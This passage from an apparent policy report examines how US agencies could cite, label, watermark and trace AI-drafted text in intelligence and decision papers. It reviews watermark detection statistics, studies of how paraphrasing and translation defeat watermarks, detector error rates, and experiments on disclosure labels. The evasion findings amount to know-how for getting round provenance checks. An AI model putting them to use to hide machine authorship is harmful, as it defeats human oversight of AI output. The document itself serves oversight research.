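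Civilian agencies have started with simpler rules. The Department of the Interior (2026) tells staff that official content "generated or significantly influenced by GenAI" should carry an appropriate citation. Writers must largely judge for themselves what counts as "significantly", but the rule covers policy papers, which Directive 206 does not.

### Finding every product that used a faulty output

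Citations can also help an agency find the products that an error may have affected. Under Directive 206, each endnote must contain an identifier that lets readers find the source unambiguously, and agencies must keep the fully sourced version of each product and submit a copy to a shared library. If Agency A learned that output A-GEN-0412 had counted a convoy twice, it could search the library for products that cited that identifier, then for products that cited those, and so on. If three products cited the output and a different four later products cited each of the three, the agency would have 15 to check.

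The agency could also search by model version. Suppose tests showed that release 3.2 often double-counted sightings when instructed to mention every one. The agency could then pull every product that cited a summary from that release, including those where nobody had yet noticed a mistake.

The search would miss any product that used the output without citing it, so the agency would also need to check its logs for people who had opened or copied the text. It would also miss the White House options paper, which is outside Directive 206 and may have no endnotes, so someone would have to work out who had received the Monday product and call them. ODNI has a policy memorandum on procedures for revised or recalled intelligence products, but a recall notice helps only if it reaches the people who relied on the original.

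In February 2026, after a much broader review of past work, the CIA retracted or revised 19 products that it said fell short of its standards, including independence from political considerations. Critics suspected that the review was itself political. Citations could not settle such a dispute, because reviewers can agree on what every source says and still disagree about whether the analyst was biased.

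A double-counted convoy is a different kind of fault, because an agency that withdrew a product over one could show sceptics the model's output, the two reports and the faulty sum. In either case, the agency would have to find the later products that relied on the withdrawn one, most quickly by checking their endnotes.

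## How can machine-drafted text be marked in a paper?

Officials whose copy has no endnotes will not see an endnote about the 02:00 summary. A mark in the text is more likely to reach the 06:00 meeting. Section D.6.b of ODNI's Directive 505 requires US intelligence agencies to inform recipients of intelligence data, "such as through a watermark", when AI "produced or substantially influenced" it. Agencies may withhold the notice when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. The watermark is only an example, and the word could mean a visible stamp, like DRAFT printed across a page, or a hidden pattern that only software can find.

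The notice could easily fail to reach the officials who make the decision. White House staff who receive the four paragraphs are recipients of intelligence data, so the analyst's agency must tell them about the model. But the officials at the meeting get the text from those staff, whom the directive does not bind.

### How much influence is substantial?

Paragraphs 2 and 4 of the 02:00 summary are easy to classify because the model wrote them and nobody changed a word. Paragraphs 1 and 3 are harder because the analyst could have replaced almost all of the model's words while keeping its judgment. For example, the model's first paragraph might have begun, "The units appear to be dispersing ahead of a possible strike," and the analyst might have changed this to "Crews seem to be spreading out in case someone attacks them."

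If an analyst wrote that the units "may be dispersing" and a model asked to tidy the grammar changed this to "are dispersing", the model would have removed the uncertainty by altering two words. A test that counted words would find almost no AI influence.

Researchers who study AI-written text also disagree about how much AI editing makes a text AI-written. The benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. The 2026 paper also separates the source of the prose from the source of the ideas. Under that scheme, the rewritten first paragraph is human prose with AI ideas, and a label about "AI-written text" would not show that the ideas came from AI.

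A practical rule would be to label any passage that a model drafted first, however much people rewrote it, and any passage in which a model changed a number, a name or a word expressing probability. An agency could check compliance against its logs. The rule would label some passages that an analyst had thoroughly rethought, but that seems a smaller mistake than leaving the dispersal judgment unmarked. Asking whether the paper would have reached different conclusions without the model is less practical, because nobody can answer that without writing the paper again.

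### The paper, the paragraph or the phrase

American classified documents already carry a portion marking, such as (S) for Secret, on every paragraph, and the whole document takes the highest classification of any portion. An agency could mark AI use in the same way, or mark larger or smaller units of text.

| Unit marked | What a reader learns at 06:00 | What the writer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | A model had some part in it | Add one line |
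| Paragraph | The model wrote 2 and 4, and an analyst rewrote its versions of 1 and 3 | Classify each paragraph and update the marks after every edit |
| Phrase | The figure of 14 launchers first appeared in the model's text | Track the origin of every run of words, which is impractical without software |

A label on the whole paper is easy to apply, but it becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Once the CIA has built AI into all its analytic platforms, nearly every product could carry the label, and readers would learn almost nothing from it.

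Phrase marks are the most precise, but a two-page paper full of them would be hard to read. They also show who wrote the words but not where a claim came from. If a policy officer read the model's total and typed "more than a dozen launchers" in the list of options, the phrase would count as human-written.

Paragraph marks look like the best compromise for a decision paper. Officials and their staff already know how to read them, and a mark at the start of a paragraph usually stays with it when someone copies it into another document. Two categories would probably be enough: model-drafted text that nobody changed and model-drafted text that a person revised. Writers unsure which applies would tend to choose the first because nobody gets into trouble for too strong a warning, which is also why cautious officials overclassify.

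### Four ways to attach a mark

A writer can state that AI was used, or software can attach that information to the file, hide it in the choice of words, or record it during editing. These methods fail in different circumstances.

| Method | Someone copies the words into another program | Someone rewrites the text | Someone translates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible statement | Survives only if copied too | Survives but may become inaccurate | Survives if the translator includes it |
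| File metadata | Usually lost | Survives, but any signature stops matching until a program signs the new version | Usually lost |
| Statistical watermark | Survives | Fades | Mostly lost |
| Editor's record of each word | Lost unless both programs support it | Survives and records the changes | Lost unless the translation tool preserves it |

### Metadata and signed credentials

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its text, such as the author's name and the date. A program could add a field recording that Model M drafted the document, but anyone could delete or change an ordinary field.

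Content credentials make undetected changes much harder. They follow an open standard that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, designed mainly for images and video. The program that creates a file writes a short history of which tool made it and what people did to it. It then computes a hash of the content and signs the hash and the history with a secret key. A reader's software can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash, which will no longer match if someone has changed the text.

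Honest edits also change the hash, so the editing program has to sign a new history that refers to the old one. In the 02:00 case, the model's software would sign the draft and the word processor would sign the analyst's version. An investigator could then see both steps in order, as long as every program used supported the standard.

The chain can easily break where it matters most here, when White House staff copy four paragraphs out of the analyst's product. The clipboard carries the words and perhaps the formatting, but normally not the signed history. Printing the paper also removes the history. Readers therefore can't infer from a missing credential whether a model wrote the text. A valid credential proves who signed the history, but the signer could have been wrong about what happened.

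ODNI's *Source Citations* describes the XML metadata format that US intelligence agencies have for citations, which puts each piece of information in a named field. The format is meant to help readers judge sources, make it easier to trace judgments back to the collected information, and let collectors see how often analysts use their reporting. If an agency cited the model's output this way, its software could display a mark beside each passage that depends on that output.

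The latest public version of the format dates from August 2015 and was revised in May 2022. It predates ODNI's December 2024 rules on citing AI, so it may not have separate fields for the details those rules cover. The encoded citation, like a credential, helps only readers whose software receives it.

### How a statistical watermark works

A statistical watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying, printing and even retyping. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out a design that many researchers still use as a benchmark. As the model chooses each word (strictly, each token), the software does the following:

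1. It computes a hash of the previous word and uses it to seed a random-number generator.
2. It uses the random numbers to split the model's vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest.
3. It raises the scores of the favoured words a little, so the model picks them more often when several words would fit.

A detector that knows the secret method can recreate the lists and count the favoured words. It doesn't need the model or the prompt. The test statistic is

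z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

where T is the number of words or word-pieces, g is the number from the favoured list and p is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies in unmarked text.

Suppose the favoured list is half the vocabulary (p = 0.5) and a 200-word passage contains 130 favoured words. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000.

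A 25-word sentence with 16 favoured words has almost the same share, 64% instead of 65%. But chance would give an average of 12.5 favoured words with a standard deviation of 2.5, so z is only 1.4. About one in ten unmarked sentences of that length would have at least 16. The mark is just as strong, but the sentence is too short to distinguish it from chance.

Rewriting has a similar effect. The table assumes that favoured words make up 65% of the model's words in the 02:00 draft and 50% of a person's, and that the analyst replaced every word of paragraphs 1 and 3.

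| Text tested | Words | Favoured words | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's whole draft | 400 | 260 | 6.0 |
| The summary after the analyst's rewrite | 400 | 230 | 3.0 |
| Unchanged paragraphs 2 and 4 together | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| One unchanged paragraph | 100 | 65 | 3.0 |
| An 800-word options paper containing both unchanged paragraphs | 800 | 430 | 2.1 |

An investigator who tested the options paper as a whole would miss the watermark, even though a quarter of the paper is untouched machine text. Testing the two unchanged paragraphs together would reveal it, but the investigator would have to know which paragraphs to test. A detector can instead scan many overlapping passages and take the highest score. This requires a stricter threshold, because each extra test is another chance for a false alarm.

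A stronger watermark can be detected in less text. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, 200-token passages contained about 160 favoured tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. At that strength, about 45 tokens would reach the threshold. But the software can only favour some words over others when more than one word is plausible. After "Barack", the next word is almost certainly "Obama", whichever list it is on. Names of missile units, place names, dates and the fixed probability terms of Directive 203 also leave few alternatives, so intelligence prose may carry a weaker mark than the web text used in most experiments.

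To watermark text, the agency must also control how the model selects words. If it rents a model from a company, it depends on the company to add the watermark and provide a detector. If it runs the model on its own machines, whoever operates the software can usually turn the watermark off. The agency could also have a second, watermarked model rephrase the finished text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found that this worked well on books and encyclopedia articles but poorly on computer code, where exact wording matters, as it does in an intelligence assessment.

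### What happens to watermarks after editing and translation

Light edits do limited damage to watermarks. *ByteMark* (2026) tested five watermarks after deleting about 15% of the words at random, and again after inserting random tokens amounting to 15% of the text. For four of the five, a marked text still scored higher than a human-written one more than 95% of the time. *ByteMark* cautions that a threshold set on unedited text may still miss edited passages.

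Paraphrasing and translation are much more damaging. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) generated 200-token texts with a small open model, then had GPT-4o-mini reword or translate them. The table shows the share that each detector still caught, at thresholds expected to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked English texts. SynthID is Google's watermark, which the researchers tested in an open-source version. DEW is their own design. ATW withstood paraphrasing best.

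| Watermark | Unchanged | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Translated into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| DEW (stronger setting) | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

DEW's signal survives translation better because it gives words with similar meanings similar boosts, so a German equivalent keeps part of the signal. But at that setting, an AI judge preferred unmarked text to DEW's about 11 percentage points more often than the reverse. The translation figures are also less certain than they look, because the researchers set the thresholds on English text and the false-alarm rate may differ in other languages.

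Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, got much worse results even on unedited text. Their detectors missed 70% to 83% of watermarked passages from small models. The test used only 30 passages per watermark, mostly stricter thresholds and different prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often a well-tuned system would fail. After paraphrasing, the detectors missed nearly every passage they had originally caught. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger 2025 test in which a single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for all ten watermarks.

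Watermarks are easier to detect in longer documents. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that paraphrasing and translating a text into Chinese and back weakened its watermark, but that the detector recovered more of the signal as the text grew longer. This is consistent with the formula for z, because even a slight surplus of favoured words becomes significant over enough text, though a two-page options paper may not contain enough.

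Better designs may narrow these gaps but can't close them. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) notes a mathematical proof that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting. *VOW* (2026) tested its own watermark against rewriting by GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and limits its claims about positive results to relatively intact text.

For decision papers, a watermark is therefore most useful for finding machine text that somebody pasted in unchanged, such as the paragraph with the double-counted convoy. But a negative result would not show that a person wrote the text, and officials at the meeting would not know the text was watermarked unless someone had run the detector and told them.

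### Can software recognize unmarked AI text?

Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero look for patterns typical of AI writing, so they work even if the model doesn't mark its output. Early detectors were notorious for flagging human writing as AI-generated. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers.

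The best current detectors rarely mistake purely human text for AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both rarely labelled them AI. *Frontier models need only one text* reports near-zero false-alarm rates when general-purpose frontier models act as detectors.

Detectors handle text that mixes human and machine writing poorly, and most decision papers will be mixed. In the admissions study, GPTZero's false alarms rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as signs of AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When the researchers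 ran AI-written versions through software designed to make text seem human, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. An analyst who used a model to correct grammar would therefore be more likely to face questions than one who disguised a machine draft.

A detector's score can mislead even when the detector works well. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might mean the probability that a machine wrote the text or the share of the text that looks machine-written. Schnell also separates three questions: whether the prose resembles a machine's, what process produced it, and whether a particular person wrote it. A detector examines the first. Directive 505 is about the second, which an agency can answer more reliably by recording the process than by analysing the prose afterwards.

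### Recording the origin of each word in the editor

An agency can set up its word processor to record where each piece of text came from. When the analyst presses a button to insert the model's summary, the program tags those words as generated and attaches the identifier of the stored output. It tags typed text as typed and pasted text as pasted, noting the source of pasted text if it can. Each tag covers a run of characters, and the program splits the run when someone edits the middle of it.

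For the 02:00 summary, the program would show paragraphs 2 and 4 as generated. A simple version of the program would show paragraphs 1 and 3 as typed, which would hide the model's judgment about dispersal. A better version would separately mark words typed over generated text and keep the deleted words, so that a reviewer could compare the original with the edit. This would also capture the human edits that AI logs tend to miss.

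The same tags could produce the paragraph marks automatically. The analyst would only have to correct the marks, which is easier than reconstructing a draft's history at 05:30.

The program can only record what people do inside it. If an analyst reads a model's answer on one screen and retypes it on another, the program will record the text as the analyst's own typing. The tags will also be lost when the text moves to a department with different software, unless both programs use a common format for them. And a program that saves every keystroke and deletion exposes half-formed thoughts to managers and investigators. Some analysts might respond by drafting elsewhere and pasting in the result, which would leave the agency with less information than before. Saving versions only when someone inserts AI text, and again when the draft goes to a colleague, would be less intrusive and still show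 most of what investigators need.

### What an AI-use statement could contain

Pfaff's proposed disclosures are for intelligence products, and California's are for police reports. A decision paper needs a shorter disclosure that also covers the policy staff's part.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes sample statements for disclosing AI use in scientific papers. They cover seven situations, including editing, summarizing literature, generating ideas and using several tools together. USGS asks authors to name the tool and version, give the date, explain what they used it for and take responsibility for the result. Authors are asked to report AI use in research or coding in the methods section and help with writing in the acknowledgments.

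The USGS samples distinguish a grammar check from a summary, which a single label would not. But most of them also include a ready-made assurance that the authors reviewed everything the AI produced. A tired writer could paste that sentence into any paper, true or not. A statement on a decision paper would be more useful if it had to name what nobody had checked. An options paper also has no methods section, so the statement should go near the top. An invented example for the 06:00 paper might read:

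> **Use of language models.** Model M drafted background paragraphs 2 and 4, which are unchanged and have not been checked against the original reports. It also drafted paragraphs 1 and 3, which an analyst rewrote. Model N wrote the first draft of the list of options, which policy staff revised. The record is A-GEN-0412.

This takes up about 50 words of an 800-word paper. An official who read it would know which paragraphs to question, and a staff member with the record number could find the draft. (Whether busy officials would trust the paper less, or simply skip the statement, is an empirical question.)

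Every paper should carry a statement on AI use, including those written without AI. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a missing statement means that nobody used a model or that somebody forgot to say so. Drafters may not know whether AI was used in the material they received, so a statement that no AI was used should cover only their own work, for example "The drafters did not knowingly use a language model."

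### "AI" or "super intelligence"?

Labels are easier to read and search for if their wording stays the same, but the US government changed its term for the technology. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the government would call AI "super intelligence". Lee (2026) reports in *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* that on the same day a State Department official told the bureau that handles the UN to change its documents.

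Executive Order 14434 extended the renaming of AI as “super intelligence” to all executive agencies on 29 September. The order covers future correspondence, reports and policy documents but leaves statutes and earlier documents as they are, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. On 6 October the Justice Department applied the new term to its official records and, when appropriate, its court filings, as Goudsward (2026) reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The State Department's October cable applies to the whole department but exempts legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

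The order defines super intelligence using the existing statutory definition of AI, which Directive 505 also uses, so the legal duty to notify recipients has not changed. That could change, because the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

The new term, "super intelligence", is a poor warning label for machine-drafted text. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the industry generally uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A foreign official or a later historian who read "drafted with super intelligence" might take it as praise for the paper. Giella also found both the old and new terms on agency websites in early December, in one case on the same page.

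The abbreviation "SI" is worse, because in classified documents it already stands for Special Intelligence, which covers information from intercepted communications. A paragraph marked (TS//SI) is Top Secret and contains such information. If agencies also used SI to mark machine-drafted paragraphs, readers could confuse a warning about authorship with a restriction on who may see the text.

Agencies can avoid both problems by describing what happened instead of naming the technology. The label "Model M drafted this paragraph" uses neither disputed term and is more informative than either. The file's metadata could also include a code for machine-drafted text that stays the same whatever the government calls the technology. A search in 2040 would then find papers from before and after the order.

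## Do AI labels change how readers judge a paper?

The 50-word AI-use statement on the 06:00 paper is useful only if it helps officials judge the paper more accurately. It should make them more doubtful of the paragraph that double-counts the convoy than of the correct paragraphs.

Suppose officials score each paragraph's reliability out of 100. With no label, they give the sound paragraphs 70 and the faulty one 60. If a label lowers those scores to 55 and 45, the officials are warier but no better at finding the mistake, because the gap is still 10 points. If it lowers them to 65 and 40 instead, the gap grows to 25 points and the faulty paragraph stands out more. Most experiments on AI labels measure only how far trust falls overall, so they don't show whether a label helps readers find mistakes.

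### Disclosure lowers trust in the writer

The best-known evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Trust in a person or firm fell every time participants learned that it had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and that clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after learning of AI use. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output. Trust also fell, though by less, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

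These figures measure trust in the person, but they don't show whether the work was bad. The professor's grading, for example, may have been good.

A label can also make people take in less of a text. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, those who learned at the start that AI had generated a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of it. If officials reacted the same way to a labelled paper, they might take in only part of a correct warning.

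A reader can distrust a text and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026) showed 1,601 Americans policy messages with different authorship labels, and the AI label did not make the messages less persuasive. Options papers also argue for policies, so officials might think less of an analyst who used AI but still accept the argument.

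### Do labels help readers catch mistakes?

In the closest test of this question, *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 American online volunteers to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. Each volunteer saw either the same authorship label on every comment or no label at all, and the labels were assigned regardless of who had written the comments.

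The sound comments scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84, but the faulty comments' scores varied by label. The last column of the table is approximate because it uses the 3.84 average for all five groups.

| Label | Average score of faulty comments | Gap from sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| AI | 2.53 | 1.31 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.25 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.47 |
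| Human | 3.35 | 0.49 |

Readers who saw the AI label were no better at spotting bad reasoning than readers who saw no label. The two labels that put a human first made readers much worse at it, and those readers also finished about three minutes sooner. Participants said they took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by a machine. An agency that labelled the 02:00 summary "prepared by an analyst with AI assistance" would therefore be using one of the most reassuring labels for a text whose faulty paragraph came straight from the model.

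A shift of almost a full point is very large for a few words of labelling, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that figure. Other studies that separate true from false content are also discouraging. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible, the opposite of its purpose. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that labelling AI-generated images in political news posts reduced belief in the posts even when their claims were true.

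Labels may do more good by prompting readers to check. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people short news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Participants could see an article's source by spending a token they believed was scarce. They checked more often with the one-line disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered trust. It described the steps that involved AI and mentioned that human editors had reviewed the article, but it didn't identify which sentences might be wrong.

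The sample was small, and participants did much of the checking because the topic interested them. Still, the one-line notice increased checking without lowering trust, which is close to what a decision paper needs. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed disclosure, and most of the others wanted a short one with details on request. A single line with a record number would suit both groups fairly well.

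### Tests with cadets, officers and soldiers

Early security research mostly studied whether people defer to AI advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers on the AI's advice, at about 25%, compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They rated their trust in a hypothetical military AI at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had the highest precision and 0.59 when it had the lowest. Both surveys predate several generations of AI models, and Lushenko's measured attitudes rather than judgments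 of a text.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In trials with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference. It could also reflect the three years between the surveys, when chatbots became common.

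Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to count people as rejecting advice when they kept a correct first answer that the AI agreed with. The number of trials in the analysis is roughly what one would expect if those cases were included.

The more useful finding for designing labels is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so favouring the tested adviser couldn't improve anyone's score, but outside an experiment a well-tested system is presumably right more often. A label such as "this model miscounts in 1 in 20 summaries" may therefore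 help officers more than the word "AI".

The largest military test is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The study used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was greatest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

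This is the closest thing to a labelling experiment on military readers, and it suggests that the source matters less to them once they have evidence to examine. But the extra detail could have made people more willing to approve bad strikes as well as good ones, so a higher approval rate isn't necessarily an improvement.

None of these experiments gave officials a written assessment containing a mistake and measured whether a label helped them find it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (July 2026), a survey of research on AI for open-source intelligence, found no paper that tested whether AI-assisted intelligence leads to better decisions.

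### Text without a label looks safer

When only some items carry a warning, readers tend to believe the others more. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured this with Instagram-style posts in Germany. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and unlabelled images gained about a fifth as much. The gain per item is small, but it applies to everything without a label. Research on credibility warnings reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) indicates that explaining the labelling policy to readers does not remove the effect.

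Nahar and colleagues' unlabelled comments got no such benefit. Readers judged them as strictly as the AI-labelled ones, probably because each volunteer saw only one kind of label and had nothing to compare it with. An older experiment with Airbnb profiles, described in the same review, supports this explanation. Attributing profiles to AI reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.

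A decision paper with paragraph marks mixes labelled and unlabelled text. If paragraphs 2 and 4 are marked, officials may read the unmarked list of options less carefully, even though a policy officer has typed "more than a dozen launchers" there from the model's faulty total. Agencies could reduce this risk by attaching the warning to the number wherever it appears, as well as to the paragraph.

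### What if every paper has a label?

Labelling everything removes the contrast between labelled and unlabelled work, but readers may then stop noticing the label. Some readers already barely notice labels. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, each of the 505 volunteers rated 32 comments with the same labelling throughout, yet 90 could not correctly say afterwards which label, if any, they had seen. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested news photographs on 2,870 British adults, who remembered poorly whether a picture was real or AI-generated. Labels did little to correct their mistakes.

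Familiarity may also weaken the reaction of people who do notice the label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found in a British sample that an AI label made text seem less accurate, but less so if the researchers had first drawn attention to the use of AI in writing. For an agency, this would mean that correct text loses less credibility, but also that the label gives less warning about text that is wrong.

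All these experiments were short, so they can't show what officials do the two-hundredth time they see the same notice. The safest design is probably to vary the notice with the facts, so that "not checked against the original reports" appears only when nobody has checked. Readers would still stop noticing that line if analysts stopped checking altogether, because it would then appear every time.

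### The incentive to hide AI use

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, warn that if writers lose credibility by disclosing AI use, some will conceal it, and those who follow the rules will be penalized even when their work is just as good.

They also found that trust falls further when someone else exposes a person's AI use than when the person discloses it. Whether this deters concealment depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose trust in an analyst falls by 18 points after disclosure and 30 after exposure (the second figure is invented). An analyst who cared only about reputation would hide the AI's part whenever the chance of exposure was below 18/30, or 60%. Readers alone won't raise the chance anywhere near 60%. In *The disclosure dilemma*, people who read professional-quality text without a disclosure did not suspect that AI had written it.

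Voluntary labelling gives writers an incentive to conceal AI use, because those who do avoid the penalty that readers apply to labelled text and may also gain the extra credibility that readers give to unlabelled text.

An agency's word processor could mark generated text automatically, so that the writer doesn't decide whether to disclose it. This works while the text stays inside the agency's software, but analysts would still have a motive to hide their use of AI, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. An analyst could retype the text or use a tool that the agency doesn't log.

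Automatic capture helps here mainly by raising the chance of exposure. An agency might push that chance above 60%, at least for its own tools, if it routinely compared its logs with finished papers, but not if it opened the logs only after a disaster.

Agencies can also make it less risky for analysts to disclose AI use. They could put an AI-use statement on every paper, name the model and the record instead of the analyst, and keep AI use out of performance reviews. Reimann and Schilke recommend that workplaces treat AI use as normal and legitimate. Nobody seems to have tested whether such measures make analysts more candid.

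### From online volunteers to the 06:00 meeting

A label could matter more or less to officials than to online volunteers. Officials know the agency that sent the paper, have often read its work before and can ask someone to check a figure, which should make a label matter less. Time pressure could make it matter more, because people short of time rely on quick cues such as who wrote something. Faults are also much rarer in intelligence papers than in an experiment where half the comments contain one, and readers who expect few errors may not look for them.

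Horowitz and Kahn defended sampling the general public by citing research in which experts' decisions were little better than ordinary people's. The later West Point results weaken that defence, so the effect sizes in this section should not be applied to cleared officials. A bare AI label probably doesn't help those officials spot faults either, since it doesn't point to any particular sentence.

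An experiment could settle many of the remaining questions. Policy staff and war college students would each read eight two-page options papers, four of them with a planted error such as a convoy counted twice. Each person would see one of four versions: no label, a line saying "drafted with AI assistance", marks on the AI-drafted paragraphs, or a statement listing what nobody had checked. Half the participants would have ten minutes per paper, and the rest would have no time limit. Some errors should be in unmarked paragraphs, to test whether marks elsewhere make readers less careful with the unmarked text.

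The main measure would be how often readers challenged the faulty passage, minus how often they challenged the matching passage in a sound paper. The researchers should also record each reader's estimate of the number of launchers and the option they chose. Suppose a good label raised challenges to faulty passages from 20% to 35% and left challenges to sound ones at 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the experiment would need about 200 faulty and 200 sound papers per label, or 50 readers per label. Testing four versions would take about 200 people, and somewhat more if each person's answers tend to be similar. West Point supplied 236 cadets from a single course.

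Label fatigue needs a longer test. For three months, some offices could put the same notice on every paper while others used notices that varied with what had been checked. In the final week, researchers could plant errors in training papers.

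## How does classification limit logs and labels?

An official may lack permission to read the label on a classified paper, and an investigator may lack permission to open the log it refers to. In the experiments on AI labels, by contrast, the researchers could show any label to any reader. Secrecy rules also affect where an agency can store a machine-written draft and how much readers elsewhere learn about its origin.

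### Levels, need-to-know and derived secrets

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the rules that still govern American classified information. Information is Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires the information. Control markings such as NOFORN, which bars sharing with foreigners, add further limits.

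Only designated officials can make the initial decision to classify information. Everyone else classifies derivatively, which means copying the markings from secret material onto any new document that summarizes it. The 02:00 analyst does this with the eleven Secret reports whether or not a model helps. But a model can make the result harder to share. If report seven is also NOFORN and the model blends it with the others in one paragraph, the whole paragraph becomes NOFORN. A careful writer would have put report seven's details in a separate paragraph.

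Derivative classification also leaves a useful record, because the writer of a document that draws on several classified sources must list them. Unlike Directives 505 and 206, Obama's order applies to White House staff, so the 06:00 options paper should have a source list on file even if it has no endnotes. However, the list might name only the analyst's product, because its purpose is to show where the classified information came from, not who drafted the text.

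### When a harmless paragraph becomes Top Secret

Section D.7.a of ODNI's Directive 505 adds rules for AI, because a model may retain data people have given it. Each agency's chief AI officer must decide whether a model has a reasonable potential to reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it does, its output takes the highest classification and strictest control markings of all that data, unless established classification guidance warrants something else. If it doesn't, the agency classifies the output like comparable work done without AI.

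Suppose Agency A had trained Model M further on its archive, which includes intercepted communications marked Top Secret, SI and NOFORN. Suppose also that paragraph 4 of the 02:00 summary only repeats an unclassified line from report two about the missile exercise the country holds every autumn.

| | If Model M could reveal the archive | If it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 2, on missile positions | TS//SI//NOFORN | Secret |
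| Paragraph 4, on the autumn exercise | TS//SI//NOFORN | Unclassified |
| What a policy officer cleared only for Secret may read | Neither paragraph | Both, with a need-to-know |

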